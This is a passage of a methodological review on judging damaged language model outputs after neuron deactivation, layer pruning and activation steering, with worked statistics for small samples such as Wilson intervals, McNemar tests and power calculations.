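Here u is the share of answers with a recognisable letter, and a is the share of those answers that are correct. If every answer from the intact Mistral-7B was recognisable, its a in Japanese was 17.5 per cent. After the intervention, a score of 7.2 per cent could mean that the model's reasoning was unharmed, with a unchanged and u down to 41 per cent. It could equally mean that its reasoning was gone and it was only guessing, with a at 10 per cent and u at 72 per cent. Tezuka and Inoue did not report u, which is needed to tell these cases apart.

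Mistral-7B also shows that readable text does not guarantee a usable test answer. The authors found its Japanese and Korean writing mostly intact, yet it scored worse than random guessing in both languages. Either the model had trouble with the test's format, or the authors missed damage that affected its scores.

### A second test with short answers

All four languages can be compared on MKQA, the set of factual questions on which Italian scores fell sharply. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 based on how many words it shares with a reference answer. Tezuka and Inoue measured how much the average score fell when they deactivated Type-1 neurons, using questions on which the intact model had scored above 0.5.

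| Fall in average score | Japanese | Dutch | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Aya expanse-8B | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

For Mistral-7B, the scores support the reading by hand. The scores fell most in Italian and Dutch, where the authors saw looping and shortened answers, and changed little in Japanese and Korean. The two methods give different results when the models are compared, since Aya expanse-8B's scores fell more than Mistral-7B's in three of the four languages, although its writing had seemed more stable.

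The Korean result for LLaMA3-8B is harder to reconcile with the authors' conclusions. They took its gibberish as a sign that the model could no longer reason or write coherently, but its average score on Korean factual questions fell only from 0.64 to 0.58. On the questions it had originally answered best, with scores above 0.8, the average fell further, from 0.84 to 0.69. The model could apparently still understand a question and give a short answer, even though it couldn't sustain a longer text. Gibberish in long answers is therefore poor evidence that everything before the writing stage has failed, though these scores don't show that reasoning survived, because the questions tested factual recall.

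### What other readers cannot check

The appendix gives no failure counts. It states that repetition in Mistral-7B's Italian "spikes markedly" and that Aya expanse-8B's Korean shows "a small drop in variety", but gives no numbers for either. Length, line breaks and distinct sentences are all easy to count, and the wording suggests that the authors may have counted them. They could also have measured variety with Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's texts overlap with each other. *EMMA-500* had already applied it to answers from PolyWrite.

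The paper prints four answers from altered models, all in the wrong language or a mixture of languages. It gives no example of gibberish or looping, so readers can't tell whether LLaMA3-8B produced jumbled words or something else, such as a single repeated fragment, which would count as looping.

The appendix doesn't mention blinding, so the readers may have known which texts came from an altered model. It also doesn't report how often the two authors agreed. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the paper, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) answered that they had used no human annotators and marked the question about instructions to participants as not applicable. They therefore published no criteria for what counted as fluent or fragmented. Readers' expectations could easily influence a judgement that variety had dropped slightly, though they could hardly make someone mistake normal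 prose in four languages for gibberish.

It is unclear whether the Dutch answers ended early, because the paper does not report the length cap or how often the model produced its end token. The checklist states that all experiments used default settings but does not list them. The Dutch answers were shorter but also contained more line breaks, so some of them may have been loops of line breaks, like the one from DistilGPT2, rather than early endings.

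### Unequal disturbances

Tezuka and Inoue did not generate open-ended texts with random neurons deactivated. This omission matters little for the gibberish, because deactivating random neurons barely affected the test scores and so probably would not have destroyed the model's writing. It matters more for the milder findings, because under greedy decoding almost any intervention would make some texts more repetitive and others less.

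The random control in the scored tests matches the number of neurons but not the size of the disturbance. A neuron can get a high transfer score only if the term it adds to the hidden state is large enough to change that state's direction noticeably, so the 1,000 chosen neurons probably contribute much more to the hidden state than 1,000 random ones. A stricter control would use random neurons whose terms are as large as those of the chosen neurons.

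Deactivating the same number of neurons also disturbed LLaMA3-8B much more than Mistral-7B or Aya expanse-8B. Tezuka and Inoue compared each model's average hidden state at layer 20 with and without the Type-1 intervention. In LLaMA3-8B, the cosine similarity between the two was −0.15 to 0.06, depending on the language, so the new state pointed in an almost unrelated direction. The similarity was 0.83 to 0.88 in Mistral-7B and 0.89 to 0.95 in Aya expanse-8B.

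This matches the order of damage found by reading the texts, but it complicates the explanation. LLaMA3-8B may depend especially heavily on the conversion into the shared space, or its 1,000 neurons may include a few that the model needs for any kind of writing, like the handful Qin and colleagues found in larger models. Deactivating the 1,000 neurons in smaller groups would help distinguish these explanations.

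### What the reading adds to the scores

Tezuka and Inoue ran the scored tests only for Type-1 neurons, so the reading is their only evidence of how Type-2 neurons affect the models' answers. The tests would also have been poor at detecting a change of language. A multiple-choice answer of B is the same whether the model is working in Japanese or Chinese. MKQA compares the answer with a reference in the language of the question, so a correct answer in another language could score close to zero and look like a loss of knowledge.

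Deactivating Type-2 neurons changed Aya expanse-8B's average hidden state at the last layer more than Mistral-7B's in all four languages. The cosine similarities were 0.70 to 0.77 for Aya expanse-8B and 0.75 to 0.90 for Mistral-7B. But reading the texts showed that Aya expanse-8B produced fewer badly broken sentences, which the internal measurements had not revealed. Perhaps part of the larger internal change moved the model towards another language in which it could still write well.

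## What fifty texts can and cannot show

A model that produces no broken answers in a sample of fifty may still produce one in every twenty overall. The failure rate in a small sample can differ a lot from the rate over thousands of prompts. The calculations below show by how much, assuming that each text answers a different prompt, drawn at random from the kind of prompt that matters, and that the reader notices every failure.

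### When no text fails

Suppose an altered model fails on a proportion p of prompts. One text is sound with probability 1 − p, and all fifty are sound with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.942

p ≈ 0.058

If none of the fifty texts fails, the failure rate is at most about 5.8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At any higher rate, fewer than one in twenty samples of fifty texts would contain no failures.

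The rule of three approximates the same bound. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, or 6 per cent for fifty texts. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a single death or complication. It works for samples of more than about 30. If Tezuka and Inoue read only six texts for each combination of language, model and setting, the full formula is needed, and it shows that six sound texts would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent.

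The bound also depends on how reliably the reader spots failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the search was before interpreting a count of zero. A reader who notices only half of all failures and finds none in fifty texts can rule out only rates above 11.6 per cent.

The upper bound of 5.8 per cent is the highest plausible failure rate, so multiplying it by a million answers gives a worst plausible case of 58,000 failures, not the expected number. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in further calculations to be cautious can backfire. It recommends working with the whole range of possible rates and including what is already known about them.

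### How easily a rare failure escapes

The same formula gives the chance of seeing a failure at least once. If the true rate is 2 per cent, that chance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, so an experimenter who reads fifty texts would miss the failure more than a third of the time. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, the experimenter needs 149 texts, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 50 texts | Texts needed for a 95% chance |
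|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |

### From a count to a range

If five of fifty texts fail, the observed rate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could be well above or below that. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± (z/2n) · √(4n · p̂(1 − p̂) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of texts, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p̂ = 0.1 and n = 50:

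- p̂ + z²/2n = 0.1 + 0.0384 = 0.1384
- (z/2n) · √(18 + 3.84) = 0.0196 × 4.673 = 0.0916
- 1 + z²/n = 1.0768

The interval runs from (0.1384 − 0.0916) / 1.0768 to (0.1384 + 0.0916) / 1.0768, or from 4.3 to 21.4 per cent. The model may fail on anywhere from one prompt in 23 to more than one in five.

A more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 1.7 to 18.3 per cent, but it breaks down when failures are rare. With no failures, the interval has zero width, which would mean that fifty texts had proved the model never fails. With one to three failures in fifty, its lower end is negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. Wilson intervals and a simple Bayesian method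 also did well with small samples.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the usual formula for evaluating language models, but mostly for tests with thousands of questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the formula for tests of that size. For fifty texts, the Wilson interval is the better choice, and standard software computes it.

### What pairing adds

Suppose the intact model loops on 5 of 50 prompts and the altered model on 11. If the two samples were unrelated, the usual test for comparing proportions would give a p-value of about 0.10. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alteration had no effect on how often the model loops. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

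A paired comparison uses more information. Suppose all five prompts that made the intact model loop are among the eleven that made the altered model loop. The intervention then broke six texts and repaired none. The exact McNemar test looks only at the texts that changed. If the intervention doesn't affect the failure rate, each change is equally likely to be a break or a repair, so the probability that all six are breaks is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64. Doubling this to allow for the opposite result gives p = 1/32 ≈ 0.031. With five breaks and no repairs, p would be 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

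In general, for b broken and c repaired texts,

p = 2 · [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, m)] / 2^(b + c)

where m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. (When b and c are equal, p is 1.) Seven broken texts and one repaired text give 2 × (1 + 8)/256 ≈ 0.070, which is weaker evidence than six and none.

For this test, a paper needs to report how many texts changed in each direction, as well as the totals. If the intervention had stopped all five of the intact model's loops and started loops in eleven other texts, the totals would still be 5 and 11, but p would be 0.21. Reporting both directions is especially important under greedy decoding, where a slight disturbance can start a loop in one text and prevent one in another.

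The exact test gives fewer false alarms than its threshold allows. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated that at the 5 per cent threshold, with 35 to 60 pairs, its false-alarm rate averaged only 2.1 per cent across their scenarios. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For a split of five to none, that gives 0.0625 − 0.03125 ≈ 0.031. The mid-p test's false-alarm rate did not exceed 5 per cent in any of their 9,595 scenarios. An experimenter should choose between the two versions before counting, since switching after a near miss makes false alarms more likely.

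Either version can be too strict about gross damage, because it ignores what is known about the intact model from outside the sample. If five texts out of five turn into gibberish, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.0625, yet hardly anyone would put this down to chance. The experimenter can easily generate thousands of texts from the intact model. If fewer than 1 per cent of them are gibberish, the probability that the intact model would produce five in a row is below one in ten billion. The five texts still give little information about the altered model's exact rate of gibberish, which could be as low as 55 per cent.

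A significant result shows only that the intervention changed the failure rate. To find out whether the chosen neurons or direction matter, the experimenter has to use the same test to compare the intervention with its matched control.

### How large an effect fifty pairs can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. If the intact model never fails, the exact McNemar test is significant only when the altered model fails on at least six of the fifty texts.

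| Share of texts the intervention breaks in the long run | Chance of a significant result with 50 pairs |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 20% | 95% |

An intervention that ruins one answer in ten would thus usually go undetected. Detection is harder still when the intact model already fails fairly often, as base models do under greedy decoding. Fagerland and colleagues considered starting rates of 10 to 60 per cent. On average, the exact test needed 49 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 25 percentage points, and 113 pairs for a change of 15. They warn that the number needed in a particular study can differ greatly from these averages.

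Miller gives a formula for planning the sample size. For greedy decoding, with one answer per prompt and the usual targets of 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, it reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · ω² / δ²

Here δ is the change in the failure rate, and ω² is the variance of that change across prompts. If an intervention breaks 12 per cent of texts and repairs 2 per cent, δ is 0.10 and ω² is 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10² = 0.13, so the experimenter needs about 102 prompts. If it breaks 7 per cent and repairs 2 per cent, δ is 0.05 and the experimenter needs about 275. These figures are rough because the formula relies on the same large-sample approximation as the familiar confidence interval.

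Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two systems, one of which 65 per cent of people prefer. A sample of 100 people detects the preference more than 80 per cent of the time, but a sample of 25 does so only about 30 per cent. With 25 people, a result is significant only if at least 18 of them, or 72 per cent, prefer the same system, so every significant result in favour of the better system exaggerates its lead. Likewise, if an intervention breaks 10 per cent of texts, a sample of fifty gives a significant result only if at least 12 per cent of its texts are broken.

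Small samples are common in language research. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons based on human ratings from a 2019 conference, and 69 per cent of them used 100 items or fewer.

### Several texts from one prompt

Fifty texts carry less information if they answer ten prompts than if they answer fifty. Under greedy decoding, five answers to the same prompt are identical except for rounding effects. Under sampling they differ, but a prompt that breaks the model once is likely to break it again. Statisticians call such related observations a cluster.

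The design effect measures the loss of information:

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of texts per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between texts from the same prompt, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With five texts per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so fifty texts give about as much information as 17 independent ones. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 16 per cent instead of 5.8 per cent. With a correlation of 1, the fifty texts count as only ten, one per prompt, and the bound is 26 per cent.

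*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much precision is lost when problems on a mathematics test share templates, differing only in names and numbers. Across random draws, scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Confidence intervals calculated without accounting for the templates stayed about as wide as before, so those meant to contain the true score 95 per cent of the time did so only 51 per cent of the time.

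Translations of one prompt form a cluster too. Miller analysed MGSM, a test of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average score, was 1.88 times as large once he took the clusters into account. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. PolyWrite also uses the same prompts in every language, so 200 texts in four languages may represent only fifty prompts. Different prompts can also be related, because several of PolyWrite's prompts belong to the same writing task. Fifty prompts from ten tasks would be less informative than fifty from all 31.

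The usual remedy is to treat the prompt as the unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question and estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing questions at random, keeping each question's paraphrases together. It cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. However, drawing whole groups in this way works poorly when there are few of them. With Qiu's ten templates, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true score 85 per cent of the time.

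Sampling more answers to the same prompts helps, but adding new prompts helps more. In an example from Miller, where prompts range evenly from very easy to very hard, sampling a second answer to each prompt reduces the variance of the average score by a third, while doubling the number of prompts reduces it by half.

### Many languages, models and settings

Tezuka and Inoue's three models, four languages and two interventions make 24 comparisons with an intact model. If each comparison had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 per cent. Checking separately for gibberish, loops, early endings and lost variety would make 96 comparisons and produce about five false alarms on average. The real figures would be lower with the exact test, which gives false alarms less often than its stated rate, and comparisons that share prompts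 are not independent. But informal reading has no fixed threshold, and a reader who notes whatever stands out, such as extra line breaks in Dutch, is in effect making many more comparisons.

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 24 comparisons, the threshold becomes 0.05/24 ≈ 0.0021, and a comparison with no repairs needs ten newly broken texts to meet it. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next smallest with 0.05/23 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings a study reports.

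Each of these corrections has to include the comparisons that showed no difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore applies them to every pair of models, not only the pairs a user might want to report. Gibberish in all fifty texts would easily remain significant after any of these corrections, while a slight loss of variety in one language probably would not.

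### Hand-picked examples

An example of a failure shows that it can happen, but not how often. If a model fails 1 per cent of the time, 500 texts contain about five failures, which is enough to fill a page of a paper. A page of examples from a model that fails half the time could look much the same.

In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) print excerpts from several text generators, including one that repeats the words "Arsenal" and "REUTERS". They explain that they chose the excerpts only to illustrate types of failure and used them in no calculation. Printing the answers to ten randomly chosen prompts would give readers at least a rough idea of how often such failures occur.

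### Gross and subtle differences

Liu and colleagues also ran a small comparison that shows what readers can learn from a few dozen texts, although it compares different kinds of model rather than one model before and after an intervention. Two people independently read 60 pairs of texts, each with one text by a human and one by a model, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose the better and more coherent text or declared a tie.

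Twenty of the pairs contained text from two sizes of GPT-2. The human text won 47.5 per cent of the judgements and the model's text 32.5 per cent, a lead of 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −20 to 47.5. The other forty pairs contained text from diffusion and flow models, which refine a whole passage over many steps instead of writing one token after another. In those pairs, the human text led by 80 points, with an interval from 63.7 to 93.8.

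Forty pairs were plenty to show that readers preferred human text to that of the diffusion and flow models, but twenty were too few to settle whether they also preferred it to GPT-2's. The interval for GPT-2 includes zero but also a human lead of more than 40 points, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 wrote as well as people. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of pairs, so if the lead stayed at 15 points, about 100 pairs would be enough to exclude zero. A study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a lead would need about 200.

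The second reader added less information than a second set of texts would have. The two readers gave the same verdict on 49 of the 60 pairs, and Liu and colleagues treated the two verdicts on each pair as a unit when they calculated the intervals. Ten pairs per model are also too few to rank the models. Human text won every judgement against one diffusion model, MDLM, and 80 per cent against another, SEDD, but even ten wins out of ten are compatible with a long-run rate of 74 per cent.

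## How the failures change as the intervention grows stronger

Tezuka and Inoue tested each model at a single strength, with 1,000 neurons either on or off. Other researchers have varied the size or place of an intervention step by step while keeping the prompts the same. They found that as an intervention grows stronger, one kind of failure can replace another.

### Removing a model's layers step by step

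Zhang and colleagues removed from none to all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, starting with the layers that changed the hidden state least. Each version answered the same 192 prompts in mathematics, programming and open-ended writing. The researchers recorded how many answers ended in a loop and measured distinct-2, the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs.

| Layers removed | Answers ending in a loop | Distinct-2 | Typical damaged text |
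|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12 | Rises steadily, reaching 84% at nine layers | Falls | A recognisable beginning, then a loop |
| From about 13 | Collapses | Rises again | Incoherent fragments |
| 35 or 36 | 100% | Not described | One token repeated |

Both a working model and a badly damaged one can have a low loop rate, so someone who counted only loops would conclude that the model recovers after the thirteenth layer, when it has actually become much worse. To loop, a model has to pick up the pattern in its own text and continue it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lightly pruned model still has enough structure to do this and the heavily pruned one does not.

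Distinct-2 has the same weakness. A ten-word loop contains only ten different word pairs, however often it repeats. A 500-word answer filled by this loop has 499 pairs, so its distinct-2 is 10/499, or about 0.02. In 500 words drawn at random from a large vocabulary, hardly any pair occurs twice, so distinct-2 is close to 1. Distinct-2 therefore rises towards 1 when loops give way to word salad.

Loops probably return at the end for a simpler reason. Attention heads are parts of layers, so once all the layers are gone, nothing carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The next token then depends only on the current token. If a token's most probable successor is itself, greedy decoding repeats it forever.

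Zhang and colleagues do not state which decoding rule they used for this sweep. They refer to an appendix for the settings, but it describes training, where the model sampled its answers at temperatures of 0.7 and 0.8. A temperature below 1 favours probable tokens more than plain sampling does, but less than greedy decoding does. If the sweep used these settings, greedy decoding would probably have produced even more loops, as it did for Lee and colleagues' pruned Llama model. The change from loops to gibberish might then have come at a different number of layers.

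Their loop detector checks the last 512 tokens of an answer for cycles of one to ten tokens, so it misses a repeated sentence of fifteen tokens. The true loop rate at nine layers may therefore be above 84 per cent. Longer loops are unlikely to explain the collapse after the thirteenth layer, because they would have kept distinct-2 low.

The same study shows why the length of a loop reveals little about the damage. Zhang and colleagues gave the pruned model's answers to the intact model and recorded the probability it assigned to each token. The typical probability was about 0.51 for ordinary tokens and about 0.99997 for tokens inside a loop, so the intact model would almost always have continued these loops too. Pruning did the damage earlier, by causing the model to enter the loop, so a loop of a thousand tokens doesn't indicate more damage than one of two hundred.

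### Answers that one attempt does not find

Zhang and colleagues removed only four layers and let the model try each problem up to 64 times. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved at least once. GSM8K and MATH500 are sets of math problems, and HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests.

| | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | Intact model, one greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
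| GSM8K | 49.0 | 72.9 | 85.2 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| MATH500 | 17.7 | 33.4 | 46.9 | 58.6 | 89.4 |
| HumanEval | 2.7 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 20.1 | 75.0 |
| MBPP | 6.6 | 15.2 | 25.3 | 35.0 | 80.5 |

They conclude that pruning had left the correct answers "demoted, not erased". The model could still produce them, but it ranked them lower than before. Wen and colleagues had already found this for short answers, and the new result extends it to whole chains of reasoning.

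One greedy answer per prompt can't show that the model has lost the ability to write anything better. To test that, an experimenter can sample more answers to the prompts that failed. If the model has a 20 per cent chance of a good answer on each attempt, ten attempts will include at least one good answer 89 per cent of the time.

The comparison with the intact model makes the pruned model look better than it is, because the pruned model gets 64 attempts and the intact model gets one. A user who received 64 different answers would also have to work out which was right. The paper describes the single-attempt scores as greedy in one place and sampled in another, so it is unclear whether they come from greedy decoding.

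The scores also show that pruning affected some problems much more than others. If the model had a 49 per cent chance of solving each GSM8K problem, it would solve 74 per cent of them within two attempts. It actually solved 62.7 per cent, so it must have solved some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever.

"Not erased" is a generous description of the model's programming ability, since it solved only a fifth of the HumanEval problems even with 64 attempts at each. It may be unable to solve the rest, or it may solve them too rarely for 64 attempts to be enough. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has only a 6 per cent chance of solving it in 64.

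Stronger pruning seems to make correct answers rarer. Zhang and colleagues took a model with nine layers removed and tried to repair it by sampling eight answers per prompt and rewarding the correct ones. Two standard methods of this kind left the score below 1 per cent on all four tests. They attribute this to the model rarely producing a correct answer to reward. Resampling is thus most informative after a mild intervention, when a single bad answer is easiest to misread.

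### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between multiple-choice scores and written answers after depth pruning, width pruning (which makes the layers narrower) and the two combined.

| | Multiple choice, intact | Multiple choice, pruned | Writing, intact | Writing, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, nine layers removed | 76.7 | 45.7 | 75.2 | 5.7 |
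| Qwen3-4B, narrower layers | 77.5 | 51.1 | 74.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, three layers removed and the rest narrower | 79.0 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 16.2 |

The multiple-choice figure is an average over four tests, on which guessing would score about 31 per cent. The writing score is an average over eight tasks. A language model graded four of these on a scale that starts at 1 out of 10, so the lowest possible average is 5 out of 100. With nine layers removed, the smaller model's writing score was almost at that minimum. The model had also lost about two thirds of its lead over guessing in multiple choice, so those tests showed part of the damage too.

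The gap between multiple-choice and writing performance is clearest in the larger model. It kept about 80 per cent of its lead over guessing in multiple choice, but only about 16 per cent of the margin between its writing score and the minimum. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 72.1 to 61.3 per cent, which looks like moderate damage. On GSM8K, where it had to write out its solutions under greedy decoding, its accuracy fell from 92.2 to 4.9 per cent.

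The same intervention can also harm some writing tasks much more than others. After its layers were narrowed, the smaller model's summaries still scored 6.95 out of 10, down from 8.76, while its GSM8K accuracy dropped from 88.0 to 2.8 per cent. Perhaps summaries hold up better because the model can reuse phrases from the source text. An experimenter who read outputs from only one of these tasks would misjudge how badly the model was damaged overall.

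### When repetition and task failure come apart

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* varied where the intervention was made but kept its size constant. The study removed one layer at a time from a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, then measured repetition in the text and performance in mathematics, programming and summarising.

Removing early or late layers tended to make the text more repetitive. In Qwen, removing layer 2 caused both more repetition and a sharp fall in performance. But Qwen and Llama also each had layers whose removal sharply reduced scores in mathematics and programming while leaving the text largely intact. Removing layer 24 of Mistral instead caused a jump in repetition with no matching fall in scores. When the researchers read the answers, they found that this model gave a valid answer and then rambled on instead of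 stopping.

In one printed example of a fluent failure, the pruned model was asked how many eggs a man collects in a week if he has 32 chickens that each lay six eggs a day. It set out the right steps in clear prose, but it gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and then 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548. The answer shows no gibberish, loops, early ending or lost variety, so a reader checking only for those four signatures would pass it as sound.

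These errors also appeared in short answers. The researchers asked simple questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only whether the model ranked the correct digit first. After they removed a quarter of the layers from three models, average accuracy on such questions fell from 72.5 to 29 per cent. Pruned models also made more syntax errors in programs, such as failing to close a bracket. Summaries stayed largely stable unless removing a layer had damaged the model's text generally. Open-ended prose, which people usually read in informal checks, is therefore a poor place to look for this kind of damage.

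*Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (Kim, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that save computing time by skipping part of the network while the model writes. One existing method, TEAL, skips neurons whose activation falls below a threshold. This resembles neuron deactivation, except that the skipped neurons change from token to token. The researchers used greedy decoding with a cap of 16,000 tokens and processed four prompts at a time.

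The accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters fell suddenly as TEAL skipped more of its neurons. With 20 per cent skipped, the model solved 92.4 per cent of MATH500, about the same as the intact model's 91.8 per cent. It still solved 90.8 per cent with 40 per cent skipped, but only 11.2 per cent with 50 per cent skipped and 2.4 per cent with 60 per cent skipped. An experimenter who tried only one setting might therefore conclude that the intervention was harmless (at 40 per cent) or that the skipped neurons were essential to mathematics (at 50 per cent).

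Almost all the failures at 50 per cent were loops. Across four models, between 96.4 and 99.2 per cent of the answers consisted mostly of repeated four-word sequences. In one case, the model had to find the probability that the product of two dice is a multiple of five. It reached the correct value, 11/36, then wrote "Wait, 11/36." over and over until it hit the length cap. The grader marked the answer wrong. A score of 11.2 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics the model could still do.

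The study's own method skips neurons in a different way, and its failures looked different. At the same 50 per cent setting, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 38.8 per cent of the problems, down from 91.0 per cent. Only 3.8 per cent of its answers were loops, so at least 57 per cent were wrong without looping. A reader who judged the two methods by repetition alone would see a large difference between them but miss most of the damage done by the new one.

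Kim and colleagues also found that the chosen setting can be a poor guide to an intervention's actual strength. With TEAL set to skip 50 per cent of neurons, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 86.8 per cent on MATH500 when it processed one prompt at a time. It scored 11.2 per cent with four prompts at a time and 1.6 per cent with sixteen. Prompts processed together have to share one choice of neurons, which TEAL makes by averaging their activations. The threshold was set for single prompts and no longer suits these averages, so the share of neurons actually skipped drifts away from 50 per cent. The effect is much larger than the rounding differences that batch size normally causes. Anyone running such a sweep therefore needs to record the share of neurons actually skipped.

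On six tests with short answers, the 50 per cent setting lowered TEAL's average score by only 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. The paper does not give the batch size for these tests, so batching, rather than answer length, may explain part of the contrast with the looping answers.

### Stronger steering and later layers

The effect of steering depends on both the strength of the push and the layer that receives it. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) pushed models from one output language towards another. For each layer, Srivastav found a direction that separates the hidden states of the two languages. A strength of 1 moves the hidden state by the average distance between the languages along that direction, and the strengths ranged from 0 to 30. Srivastav generated about 1.32 million texts from seven models, almost all with the push applied at a single layer, and mapped the rate of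 repetition for each layer and strength.

On these maps, repetition occurs mostly when a strong push is applied to a late layer. Granite-4.1-8B stayed relatively stable under weak steering and became repetitive in its later layers as the strength rose. In Llama-3.1-8B, the repetition also spread through the middle layers. Srivastav combined 20 sweeps, each covering every layer of one model in one direction, and all 20 showed some failure in the late layers under a strong enough push. The failures typically began about three quarters of the way through the network. The last layer was clearly worse than its neighbours in only 12 of the 20 sweeps.

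Even within one model, the kind of failure depended on the direction of steering. When Srivastav pushed Qwen3.5-2B from Chinese to English in the late layers, the text became repetitive and the model's probabilities concentrated on a few tokens. In the other direction, the text could become just as repetitive without the same concentration. How much steering a model tolerated also depended on the direction. For the larger Qwen3.5-9B, 82.5 per cent of the texts from the sweep towards English were in the right language and not highly repetitive, compared with 6.6 per cent towards Chinese.

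All the texts were generated with greedy decoding and were at most 40 tokens long. That is too short for a 25-token sentence to appear twice, or for a loop that starts at the fiftieth token to appear at all. The maps therefore show only where repetition begins almost immediately. A layer and strength that look safe on them may still produce loops in an answer of normal length.

As steering grows stronger, the output can change language well before it starts to loop. In one example, a small Llama model received a Spanish sentence about laboratory mice. It answered in a mixture of Spanish and English at strength 1, and in fluent English at strength 2. At much higher strengths in the last layers, the output may be entirely in the intended language but have already collapsed into repetition. Srivastav therefore warns that output in the intended language is not sufficient proof that steering has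 worked.

Another early failure appeared when Srivastav steered Qwen3.5-2B from English towards Chinese while it wrote out its answers to 200 multiple-choice science questions.

| | Correct | Answers in a valid format | Correct among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 92.0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Moderate steering | 80.5% | 87.0% | 92.5% |
| Strong steering | 0% | 0% | – |

Tezuka and Inoue's scores lacked this breakdown. Under moderate steering, the loss came entirely from answers that the scorer could not use. The answers the model completed properly were as accurate as before, since 0.87 × 0.925 gives the observed 80.5 per cent. Under strong steering, the score of zero again reflects missing answers.

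Equal strengths do not mean equal disturbances, because hidden states differ in size between layers and models. Srivastav therefore also reports the relative size of the push:

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

The ratio ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖ is the length of the push divided by the length of the hidden state before the push. A push of length 5 gives a ρ of 0.5 if the hidden state has length 10, but only 0.05 if it has length 100. Many successful settings had a fairly small ρ, and degenerate text was more common when ρ was large. Plotting failures against ρ makes it easier to see whether one layer is more fragile than another or just received a bigger push relative to its hidden state.

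Srivastav also pushed the models in random directions by the same amount. At layer 18 of Qwen3.5-2B, the language direction turned 99.4 per cent of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random direction, so the change of language depends on the direction. Srivastav does not report the same comparison for repetition, so any push of that size might cause the late loops.

### Damage that builds up over a conversation

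An intervention can also do more harm the longer it stays in place. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be cold and dismissive, then steered it towards compassion. An unsteered copy of the model played a distressed person seeking support. The two copies held 40 conversations of ten turns each, and the researchers measured the share of four-word sequences repeated within each answer.

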